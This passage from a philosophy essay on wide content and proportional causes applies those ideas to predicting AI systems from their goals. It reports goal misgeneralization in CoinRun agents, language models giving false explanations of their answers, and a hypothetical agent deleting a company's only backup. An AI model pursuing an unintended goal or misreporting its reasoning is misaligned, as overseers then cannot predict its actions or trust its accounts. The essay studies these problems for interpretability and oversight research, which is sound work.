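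An opponent of wide content can point out that T and E together predict getting water as well as W does. Anyone who knows whether Oscar seeks the watery stuff, and whether that stuff is water, knows whether he will get water. This is Egan's proposal that psychologists should use narrow states and treat the surroundings as a separate factor. Hardcastle (1997), in *[Explanation] Is Explanation Better*, defends a similar view, arguing that most psychologists already work with a kind of narrow content that allows for enough reference to the environment. In her view, their explanations are better than wide ones by the standards Robert Wilson proposed in defense of wide psychology.

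For this one effect, W still scores higher than T and E together on Gebharter and Eronen's measure, at 1 compared with about 0.41. The pair scores lower because it has 2 bits of entropy, and some of that detail is irrelevant to getting water. For example, if someone is not thirsty, it makes no difference what is in the taps.

A variable that fits one effect perfectly may be of little use for others. In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Hitchcock gives the example of a 32-pound picture that falls from a hook that holds up to 20 pounds. We could say that the picture fell because it weighed more than 20 pounds, or we could give its exact weight and add, as a separate statement, that this hook fails above 20. Hitchcock prefers the exact weight because it also helps determine what the picture costs to ship and whether he can lift it. Woodward agrees that different effects may call for different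 levels of detail, and that a model of several effects may need the finer level.

T and E are like the exact weight. From them together, we can predict whether someone will reach, get water or get twater. W is enough for getting water but is a poor predictor of reaching or getting twater. So the case for citing the wide desire is strongest when we care about a single effect that involves water itself, and weaker when we want one model for everything Oscar does.

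### Whether wanting and getting are linked only by definition

In the model, wanting water and getting water are true of exactly the same people, because we defined each as the combination of T and E. The 0.811 bits may therefore reflect our definitions rather than a causal connection. Fodor proposed his no-conceptual-connection test to exclude cases of this kind.

Suppose thoughts about water lead Oscar to drill for water, while thoughts about twater lead his twin to drill for twater. Fodor grants that the difference between their thoughts is responsible for the difference between their drillings. But it is a conceptual truth that thoughts that differ in this way lead to actions that differ in this way, so he concludes that the difference between the thoughts is not a difference in causal power.

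Baker recounts how Stephen Stich found a gap in the test. If water is President Bush's favorite drink, then being about Bush's favorite drink would pass, because it is not a conceptual truth that thoughts about Bush's favorite drink lead to drilling for water. Fodor did not want this result, so he added a condition to exclude properties that belong to an action only because water thoughts are conceptually tied to water behavior. He contrasted this with a person who gets a headache from thinking about topology. Headaches are painful, so the thinking leads to pain, but only because topology happens to cause headaches.

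Whether someone is drilling *for* water depends on what they are after, so it is easy to see why Fodor thought the connection conceptual. But it is not a conceptual truth that people who want water get it, even if nothing stops them from drinking. If someone moved Oscar to Twin Earth overnight, he would still want water, but he would get XYZ from the tap.

This doesn't show in the model because E stands for both the liquid in Oscar's past, which helped to fix what he wants, and the liquid now in his glass. Suppose we separate the two and let each be water half the time, independently of the other. W then carries only 0.074 bits about getting water, while T still carries 0.311. W carries even that much only because everyone who wants water seeks the watery stuff. Among people who seek it, whether they want water or twater gives no information about which liquid they will get.

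A defender of wide content can therefore describe the effect in two ways, each with a drawback. If the effect is that Oscar reaches *for water*, it would still occur if he were moved to Twin Earth, but its link to his desire is conceptual. If the effect is that he gets water, the link is not conceptual, but it holds only where the liquid around him now is the kind he learned about. In practice it nearly always is, and this fact about the world is why knowing what people want is such a good guide to what they will get.

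Baker offers a case that she thinks passes Fodor's test outright. English speakers use "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. People in another community have a word that sounds the same but use it only for jadeite. Two internal duplicates, one from each community, appear on identical quiz shows, where the host asks each to identify a piece of nephrite. Both answer, "The stone is jade." The English speaker wins the grand prize and retires, while the duplicate loses and goes back to a dreary job. Their beliefs have different truth conditions, and it is not a conceptual truth that having a belief with certain truth conditions wins someone a prize.

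The example shows that Fodor's test admits more than he intended, but it is less clear that the belief's content made the difference. If the English speaker had given the same answer on the other community's show, the judges would presumably have marked it wrong, whatever she meant by it. So the prize seems to depend on which show she was on, much as the liquid Oscar gets depends on which tap he uses. Fodor's requirement that we compare causes across contexts would exclude both cases, though on Baker's view it would also exclude being a planet.

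### Which causes people prefer to cite

Psychologists have tested whether people's causal judgments favor proportional causes. Lien and Cheng (2000), in *Distinguishing Genuine from Spurious Causes*, propose that people represent a cause at the level of generality where it makes the largest difference to the probability of the effect, a contrast measured by P(e | c) − P(e | not c). For example, "smoking cigarettes" has a larger contrast for lung cancer than "inhaling fumes", which includes harmless steam, or "smoking Virginia Slims", which excludes other harmful brands.

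In the water case this measure agrees with mutual information. The contrast for reaching is 1 for T and ⅔ for W, while the contrast for getting water is ½ for T and 1 for W.

Lien and Cheng ran two experiments with candidate causes whose correlation with an effect did not by itself show causation. They varied whether participants had already learned a more general causal pattern. This knowledge influenced which candidates participants accepted as genuine causes. Woodward reads the results as strong evidence that something like proportionality affects causal judgment, although Lien and Cheng do not use the term.

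Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, tested the preference for general causes more directly, in six experiments with 2,364 participants. In the first, 450 people read about experiments on insects, mushrooms or rocks. In the insect version, 70 percent of larvae raised in a warm, dry tank developed blue wings, compared with 1 percent in cold tanks. The figure for warm, humid tanks was 70, 85 or 98 percent, depending on the group. Participants then rated how good it would be for a summary to include claims such as that a warm tank causes blue wings, or that a warm, humid tank does.

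When humidity made no difference, participants on average rated the general claim higher. At 85 percent, leaving out humidity loses 0.01 bits of information, and the ratings did not differ significantly. At 98 percent, it loses 0.06 bits, and participants preferred the detailed claim. The share of people who strictly preferred the general claim fell from 36 to 21 to 10 percent across the three cases. So people respond to how much information a general claim loses. But even when humidity made no difference, most participants did not rate the general claim higher than the detailed one.

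The third experiment, with 458 participants, compared information loss with Lien and Cheng's contrast. Kinney and Lombrozo constructed cases in which the two measures led to different predictions, and participants' ratings matched the predictions based on information loss.

Participants' ratings also depended on how they would use the information. In the fourth experiment, 372 participants decided either which headache medicines a pharmacy should stock or which training programs a company should require. In the medicine version, Type-1 Reptol, an invented drug, helped either 85 or 98 percent of patients, and Type-2 helped 70 percent. Some participants had to stock any medicine that helped at least half of patients, so the type made no difference to their decision. Others had to stock only medicines that helped at least 80 percent, so the type mattered. Across both versions, participants rated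 the general and the detailed claim about equally when the detail made no difference to their decision, and preferred the detailed claim when it did. Kinney and Lombrozo excluded 408 people who failed comprehension checks, more than they kept, but the pattern was similar with everyone included.

By analogy, someone who only wants to keep Oscar's hand away from a candle does not need to know which liquid he wants, but someone who manages a supply of H2O does, if some customers may want twater.

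The sixth experiment is evidence against explaining these preferences simply by rules of polite conversation, which is how Bontly suggested explaining proportionality in general. In a game, 202 people chose between two notes for their own later use, one with only the information that mushrooms were stronger remedies than flowers and one with a ranking of all five remedies. People were less likely to buy the detailed note when it cost more, and more likely to buy it when the remedies varied widely in strength. A second version of the experiment confirmed the effect of cost but not the effect of how much valuable information the shorter note left out.

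None of Kinney and Lombrozo's experiments asked about beliefs or desires, and nearly all concerned general claims. Explanations of single events may work differently. Kinney and Lombrozo cite an earlier study by Bechlivanidis and colleagues, which found that people prefer concrete explanations of particular events even when the added detail does not help predict them. People may therefore prefer "Oscar reached for the glass because he wanted water" to "Oscar reached for the glass because he wanted something he took to be in it", even if the movement of his arm did not depend on his wanting water in particular.

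## Predicting an AI's actions from the things its goals are about

In nearly every example so far, something had already happened, such as Oscar reaching for a glass or Sophie pecking at a chip, and the problem was to decide which property to cite in explaining it. People who build or supervise AI systems often want to predict what a system will do next, and a natural way to do this is to ask what its goal is. The goal may be about a coin in a game, a folder on a server or a customer's refund. If goals like these have wide content, the two defenses should bear on whether we can use the goals to predict anything.

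### Explaining an act and forecasting one

When we explain an act, we can work out the circumstances afterwards. If Oscar had ignored the glass, we might have learned that he thought it held gin. To predict what he will do, we have to know in advance what he will believe about the glass, how thirsty he will be and whether anything will distract him. So an explanation can be correct even though nobody could have used it to predict the act.

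The program model supports the conditional forecast that if a system has a certain goal and is in circumstances of a certain kind, it will act in a certain way however the goal is realized. The forecaster doesn't need to know how the system stores the goal, which helps when a company replaces the system with a version that works differently inside. But the forecast is reliable only across the realizers and circumstances for which invariance holds. When we explain why a man died holding an aluminum ladder, we can ignore the possibility of a conducting film that vaporizes, because we know his ladder had none. But we may not know, before a new version of an AI system acts, whether it realizes its goal in some equally unusual way.

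Proportionality helps us choose a description of the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. The mouse may be after that particular piece, any cheese at all, or an end to its hunger. All three descriptions fit the run, but they lead to different predictions about what the mouse would do if someone replaced the cheese with bread. "It wants cheese" is too specific if the mouse would run to any food, since it wrongly suggests that the mouse would ignore the bread, and "it wants food" is too general if the mouse would run only to cheese. To find the proportional description, which is neither too specific nor too general, we have to know what the mouse would do in situations we may never have observed.

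Both defenses assume that Oscar wants water and address only whether this matters to his reaching. With an AI system, it is often doubtful that the system has the goal at all, and the evidence that it does is often the kind of behavior we want to predict. Rajcic and Søgaard examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behavior well by supposing that it is pursuing that goal. On this definition, saying that a mouse turned left because it wanted cheese is nearly as uninformative as saying that a glass broke because it was fragile. But a forecast can still be informative. If the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese has fitted its behavior in a hundred mazes, we can use it to make a definite prediction about the next maze, and that prediction could be false.

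Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study mathematically how far past behavior supports such claims. They assume that a model of the world guides an agent, and derive bounds on how the agent will behave in new environments given only data about its past behavior. The bounds limit every forecast that relies on behavior alone, so describing the goal in better words cannot remove them.

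Rajcic and Søgaard conclude, more skeptically, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In a maze with no cheese, for example, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so the definition cannot distinguish a mouse that is searching for cheese from one that is wandering at random. They think a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. But once we have chosen a model, its fit can be an objective matter, like whether a road map matches the roads. Proportionality does not settle which model to choose, because whether a cause is proportional to its effect depends on which alternatives we count as relevant.

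### Two beliefs in one network

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. A piece of information is usually spread across many weights, and the same weights help to store many other pieces. Around 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that if minds work like this, we would have reason to doubt commonsense psychology. We ordinarily think that someone can have two beliefs and act on only one of them. If a single set of weights stores both beliefs, there seems to be no fact about which one caused the action.

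Jackson and Pettit answered in 1990 with program explanation. In an example close to theirs, Jill walks to the library, believing that it is open and that her umbrella is in the hall. Suppose that a single distributed state realizes both beliefs and moves her legs. If some other state, unrelated to umbrellas, had realized her belief that the library was open, she would still have gone. If she had been in a state that realized only the belief about the umbrella, she would have stayed at home. So the belief about the library, but not the one about the umbrella, programs for her walk, just as the ladder's conductivity, but not its opacity, programs for the man's death.

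This is a good reply to the claim that sharing a state erases the difference between the two beliefs. But it rests on the assumption that Jill could have had one belief without the other, and researchers can try to check this kind of assumption in an artificial network. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They found a middle layer that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and retrained it so that the model said "Rome" instead. The edited model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

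The edit therefore changed something less general than a belief about where the tower is. Someone who thought the edited model believed that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would have predicted its travel advice correctly but its answer to the reversed prompt incorrectly. Jackson and Pettit's argument shows that two beliefs in one network can differ in relevance, but not that the states in a given network amount to the beliefs we would naturally attribute to it.

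### The agent and the coin

A description of a system's goal can explain everything the system has done and still lead to bad forecasts. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the best-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to play the game CoinRun by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. A runner starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only source of points. The levels varied widely, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

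The agents learned to play well, and "it ran right because it was after the coin" seemed to explain every successful run. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in new surroundings keeps its skills but seems to use them for a different goal from the one that training rewarded.

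Moving the coin separated two candidate causes that had always gone together, the coin and the end of the level. Yablo's principle could not have settled which one was the cause, because a coin can lie anywhere and a level can end without one, so neither is part of the other. The test for difference-making rules out the coin's location as the cause if the agent runs right whether the coin is ahead of it or behind it.

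In a related experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding mazes in which the red line lay on the way to the gem, the agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time. Being yellow is part of being a yellow line, and the agent usually went to something yellow that was not a line. So the color screens off the more specific property, as redness does for Sophie, and "it goes to yellow things" predicts the agent's actions better than "it goes to yellow lines".

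"Reaching the end of the level" is also ambiguous, since it might mean getting to the wall or going as far right as possible. To find out which the agents were doing, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going. This supports "move right" over "get to the wall" as a description of the goal.

Evidence from inside the agent suggested the opposite. Each agent had one part that chose moves and another, the critic, that helped to train the first by estimating how much reward was still to come. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. In a typical run through the permeable wall, the estimate was highest when the runner was just left of the wall. Someone who had inferred the agent's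 goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop there.

A skeptic about goals might suggest a third candidate, some pattern in the image that triggers the move to the right. Such a trigger is closer to the action than a coin or a wall is, but a list of triggers would be very long, because the levels look different and the runner has to jump, wait or dodge as each requires. "It goes right and avoids what would kill it" covers them all, much as the desire to get onto the roof unifies the cat's many possible brain states in Yablo's unity model. The triggers matter more when the short description fails. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) shows a level in which a similar agent stopped on the left, near some monsters, and stayed there. Predicting that would require knowing more about how the agent responds to what is on the screen.

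Armstrong and colleagues also show that an outcome can be weak evidence of a goal. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels where the coin was placed at random, but a simple program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 percent. They think the agent probably did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Someone who saw only the levels where the agent got the coin might have concluded that it was after the coin. In another level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

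The experiment is awkward for some theories of wide content. According to Chalmers, on teleological theories a state represents what it correlated with in the environment where evolution or learning shaped it. During training, the agent's internal states correlated equally well with the coin and with the end of the level, but only the coin brought reward. Such a theory could therefore imply that the agent wants the coin and is mistaken about where to find it. The agent would be like Oscar after a move to Twin Earth, who still wants water but fills his glass with XYZ. On this reading, the agent's wide goal helps to explain why training produced an agent that runs right, but anyone who used that goal to predict the next run would usually be wrong. On other theories, content depends on how a system now uses its states, so the agent's goal would be to reach the right-hand side. A forecaster has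 reason to use that description even if the teleological theory is correct.

Later work has mostly tried to train agents that are correctly described as pursuing the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of a level could handle coins placed anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues used a method owned by their company, Aligned AI, which compared training levels with 50 new levels and produced two hypotheses about what the reward was for. After a person chose the right one, the retrained agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents were more robust when training focused on reducing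 regret, the gap between what an agent achieves and the best it could have achieved, than when training used randomly varied levels. In the program model's terms, such changes widen the range of circumstances in which "it is after the coin" supports correct predictions.

Nearly all this evidence about goals comes from the agents' behavior. Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all. It compares the probability of the agent's path if the agent were pursuing one of many possible goals with the probability of that path if the agent were following a fixed routine. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing some goal, and about 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Because the test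 uses only the path, it cannot provide evidence about the goal that is independent of behavior.

### Testing a description from the inside

Moving a coin changes an agent's surroundings, but researchers can also change a network's internal states to test a claim about what happens inside it. Under the theory of causal abstraction, a simple description captures the causal structure of a complicated system when, roughly, each change to a variable in the description corresponds to a change in the system with matching results.

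*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we hypothesize that the network adds the first two, stores the sum somewhere, and then adds the third.

1. We run the network on 4, 5 and 6, and record its state at the place where we think it stores the first sum.
2. We run it on 1, 2 and 3, but at that place we substitute the recorded state.
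3. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, instead of 6.

If we run the network on (x, y, z) and substitute the state from a run on (x′, y′, z′), the output should be x′ + y′ + z. If this holds for every pair of inputs, the state at that place plays the role of the first sum.

This resembles the invariance test for program explanation, except that researchers can carry it out. 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 have the same sum, though the network may be in a different state after adding each pair. If the sum is what matters, swapping one state for the other should not change the output. Substituting a state that stands for a different sum should change the output by the right amount. This second test is closer to Pettit's notion of difference-making.

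The method also improves on a common alternative, training a probe, which is a small separate program that learns to read some fact from a network's internal states. Geiger, Lu and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe succeeds even though the information it finds plays no part in producing the output. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but an intervention is needed to show that the network uses it.

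*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard 2025) connects this method with representation. Its example is a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of pictures, such as two diamonds and two smiling faces, and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or differ in both. One way to do this is to judge each pair and then compare the two judgments. On the paper's account, an internal state represents that the two faces have the same expression if it carries information about whether they do, the system uses this information in the task, and the state could misrepresent the faces.

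But Geiger, Harding and Icard assume that the inputs and outputs already have content, and set aside how they got it. Without this assumption, interventions inside a network cannot determine wide content. A network that controls a pump using a sensor in a tank of water could have an internal duplicate on Twin Earth whose sensor is in a tank of XYZ. Substituting one internal state for another would have the same effect on both networks' signals to their pumps. These tests might show that a state stands for the level of the liquid in the tank, but not which liquid it is.

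One could extend the causal model to include the system's surroundings, since causal abstraction is not restricted to what is inside a network. Moving the coin would then be an intervention on one of the variables, and such interventions would reveal which features of its present surroundings the system responds to. They would not reveal content that depends on the system's history, because two systems with different histories can respond to the same features now.

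A more technical problem is how freely researchers may redescribe a network's states. Trained networks rarely store a judgment in a single unit, so some redescription is necessary. But Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues that implies the test would be trivial if every redescription were allowed. Any network that solves a task and meets some modest further conditions would count as implementing every algorithm for that task. On the levels used in training, "go to the coin" and "go to the right" lead to much the same moves, so an unrestricted test on those levels could support either description.

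Geiger, Harding and Icard accept even a contrived redescription as a case of implementation, but they say that not all of these cases are explanatory. They think good explanations help predict what a system will do with new inputs. If a child solves the task by judging each pair and comparing the judgments, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, we should conclude that she represented at most sameness of expression, not sameness in general. This gives a practical reason to prefer natural causes, as Yablo does. Even if a contrived description matches everything a system has done so far, we have little reason to expect it to match what the system does next.

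### Measuring goals in language-model agents

Much recent research concerns agents in which a language model chooses each action by writing text. These agents usually have a goal in their instructions, which gives a forecaster some evidence besides the agent's behavior. But an agent may not fully pursue that goal, and other things may influence it too.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities for a given goal. They compare its actual performance with random performance and with the best it could do given its abilities:

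goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (best possible with its abilities − random)

A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, even if these are poor. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it can measure each block as often as it likes with an inaccurate instrument. Everitt and colleagues also gave the model measuring as a separate task, to find out how well it can measure. Most of the models they tested in March and April 2025 scored below 1. They often took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Much more capable models have since replaced them, so the scores are out of date. The distinction between having an ability and using it is still useful, because someone who knows a system's goal and abilities may overestimate what it will achieve if it does not use those abilities fully. One cannot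 tell from a low score which goal the model is pursuing.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine tests of behavior with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, move one step at a time to a goal square on a grid with walls. The model received the whole grid as text. Its moves were worse on larger grids and grids with more walls, but reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference.

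In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model always fetched the key first. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, so the key had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suspect the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. A forecast based only on the goal in the prompt would have missed these detours.

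The probes partly explained other errors. From the model's internal states, Arghal and colleagues reconstructed a rough map of each grid, which located the model and its goal to within two squares on average. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9 percent were right on the reconstructed map. So when the model moved away from the goal, it was often moving towards the goal's position on its internal map. Some wrong moves would fit a mistaken map by chance, so the maps may explain a smaller share of the errors.

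Across all moves, the goal's real position in the surroundings was the better guide, although the previous result looks like support for internal causes. Averaged over the grid sizes, about 87 percent of the model's moves were right on the real grid and 82.5 percent were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the reconstructed grid may have scored lower because they reduced a blurred map to a single location for the model and a single location for the goal. When they allowed several candidate locations, the reconstructed maps fitted more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more locations also makes a move more likely to count as right.

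It is also unclear whether the model used the map that the probes found. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal states with states from grids where the goal or the model was in a different place. The model's moves did not change when they replaced states in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had read the map. The moves changed only when they replaced states in every layer at once, at the text of the grid or just before the answer. By the three conditions for representation, the map carries information about the grid, but these experiments do not establish that the model uses that information in the form the probes found.

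Another source of evidence is what agents write about their own goals. *Technical Report* (2025), on goal drift in language-model agents, compared agents' stated goals with their behavior in long simulations where their goals changed, and found that the two generally matched. The longer the agents spent on an intermediate goal, the further both their statements and their actions departed from the goal in their original instructions. Such statements are still behavior, but they are distinct from the actions we want to predict, so they help with the circularity.

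Models' written reasoning is not always reliable, however. Chalmers cites work by Turpin and colleagues in which models often gave false explanations of their answers. He proposes a more ambitious aim, *thought logging*, which would list a system's goals, judgments and probabilities as they change. Knowing that a system's internal states involve the idea of a war is not enough to predict what it will do, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one whose goal is to start one. Chalmers finds that existing probes can detect something like beliefs but do not obviously extend to goals.

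### An internal state and a description of the surroundings

An opponent of wide content can say that a forecaster would do better to describe a system's internal state and its surroundings separately. Egan recommended this for psychology, and in the information calculations the two together predicted everything that the wide desire did, and more. Chalmers thinks that people who interpret AI systems have three ways to deal with content that depends on the environment. They can include facts about the environment, report only narrow contents, or, where facts are missing, use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".

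The case for separate descriptions is in one respect stronger for AI than for people, because human twins with identical internal states exist only in thought experiments, while companies routinely run many copies of one model. Suppose two companies run the same model and instruct it to delete a folder called "old". If the copies receive the same input and neither system adds randomness, they will be in the same internal states and issue the same command. One deletes some unwanted drafts, and the other deletes the only backup of the company's accounts. We can predict the command from the model's internal state alone, but to predict what will be lost we also need to know what each folder contains.

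We could instead describe the second copy as aiming to delete the backup, and that description does predict the loss. But we can give it only if we have already looked in the folder, so wide descriptions also require knowledge of the surroundings. We overlook this in Oscar's case because everyone on Earth knows what comes out of the taps.

The internal state is usually harder to find out about. Chalmers notes that researchers can know nearly everything about the computations in an AI system, which they can't with a brain, but he says that no broad and reliable techniques exist yet for turning this knowledge into a list of goals. He grants that an explanation in terms of the algorithm alone will often predict better than one in terms of beliefs and goals, though it may leave out why the system acted and may miss generalizations. Someone could predict a system's actions from its algorithm by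 running a copy of it, but the copy needs realistic input, which requires a much more detailed description of the future surroundings than "there will be a coin somewhere in the level".

The coin agents show that good forecasts do not always require examining an AI's internals. Researchers established that the agents would keep running right just by moving the coin and making the wall permeable, whereas the critic's estimates suggested the wrong goal. These experiments were easy to run because the researchers could change one feature of the game at a time. Many of the relevant changes would be too dangerous to test on a system that manages a hospital's records or a country's power supply, and a simulation may leave out the feature that matters.

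If a system's surroundings are like those in which researchers have tested it, describing its goal by its object is usually the easier way to predict its actions, and the separate descriptions add little. If the surroundings are different, the forecaster needs to know which features of the old ones the system was responding to, and the name of the goal does not include that information. "It is after the coin" was accurate enough on the training levels, but it was no help in predicting that the agent would run past the coin when the coin was moved.
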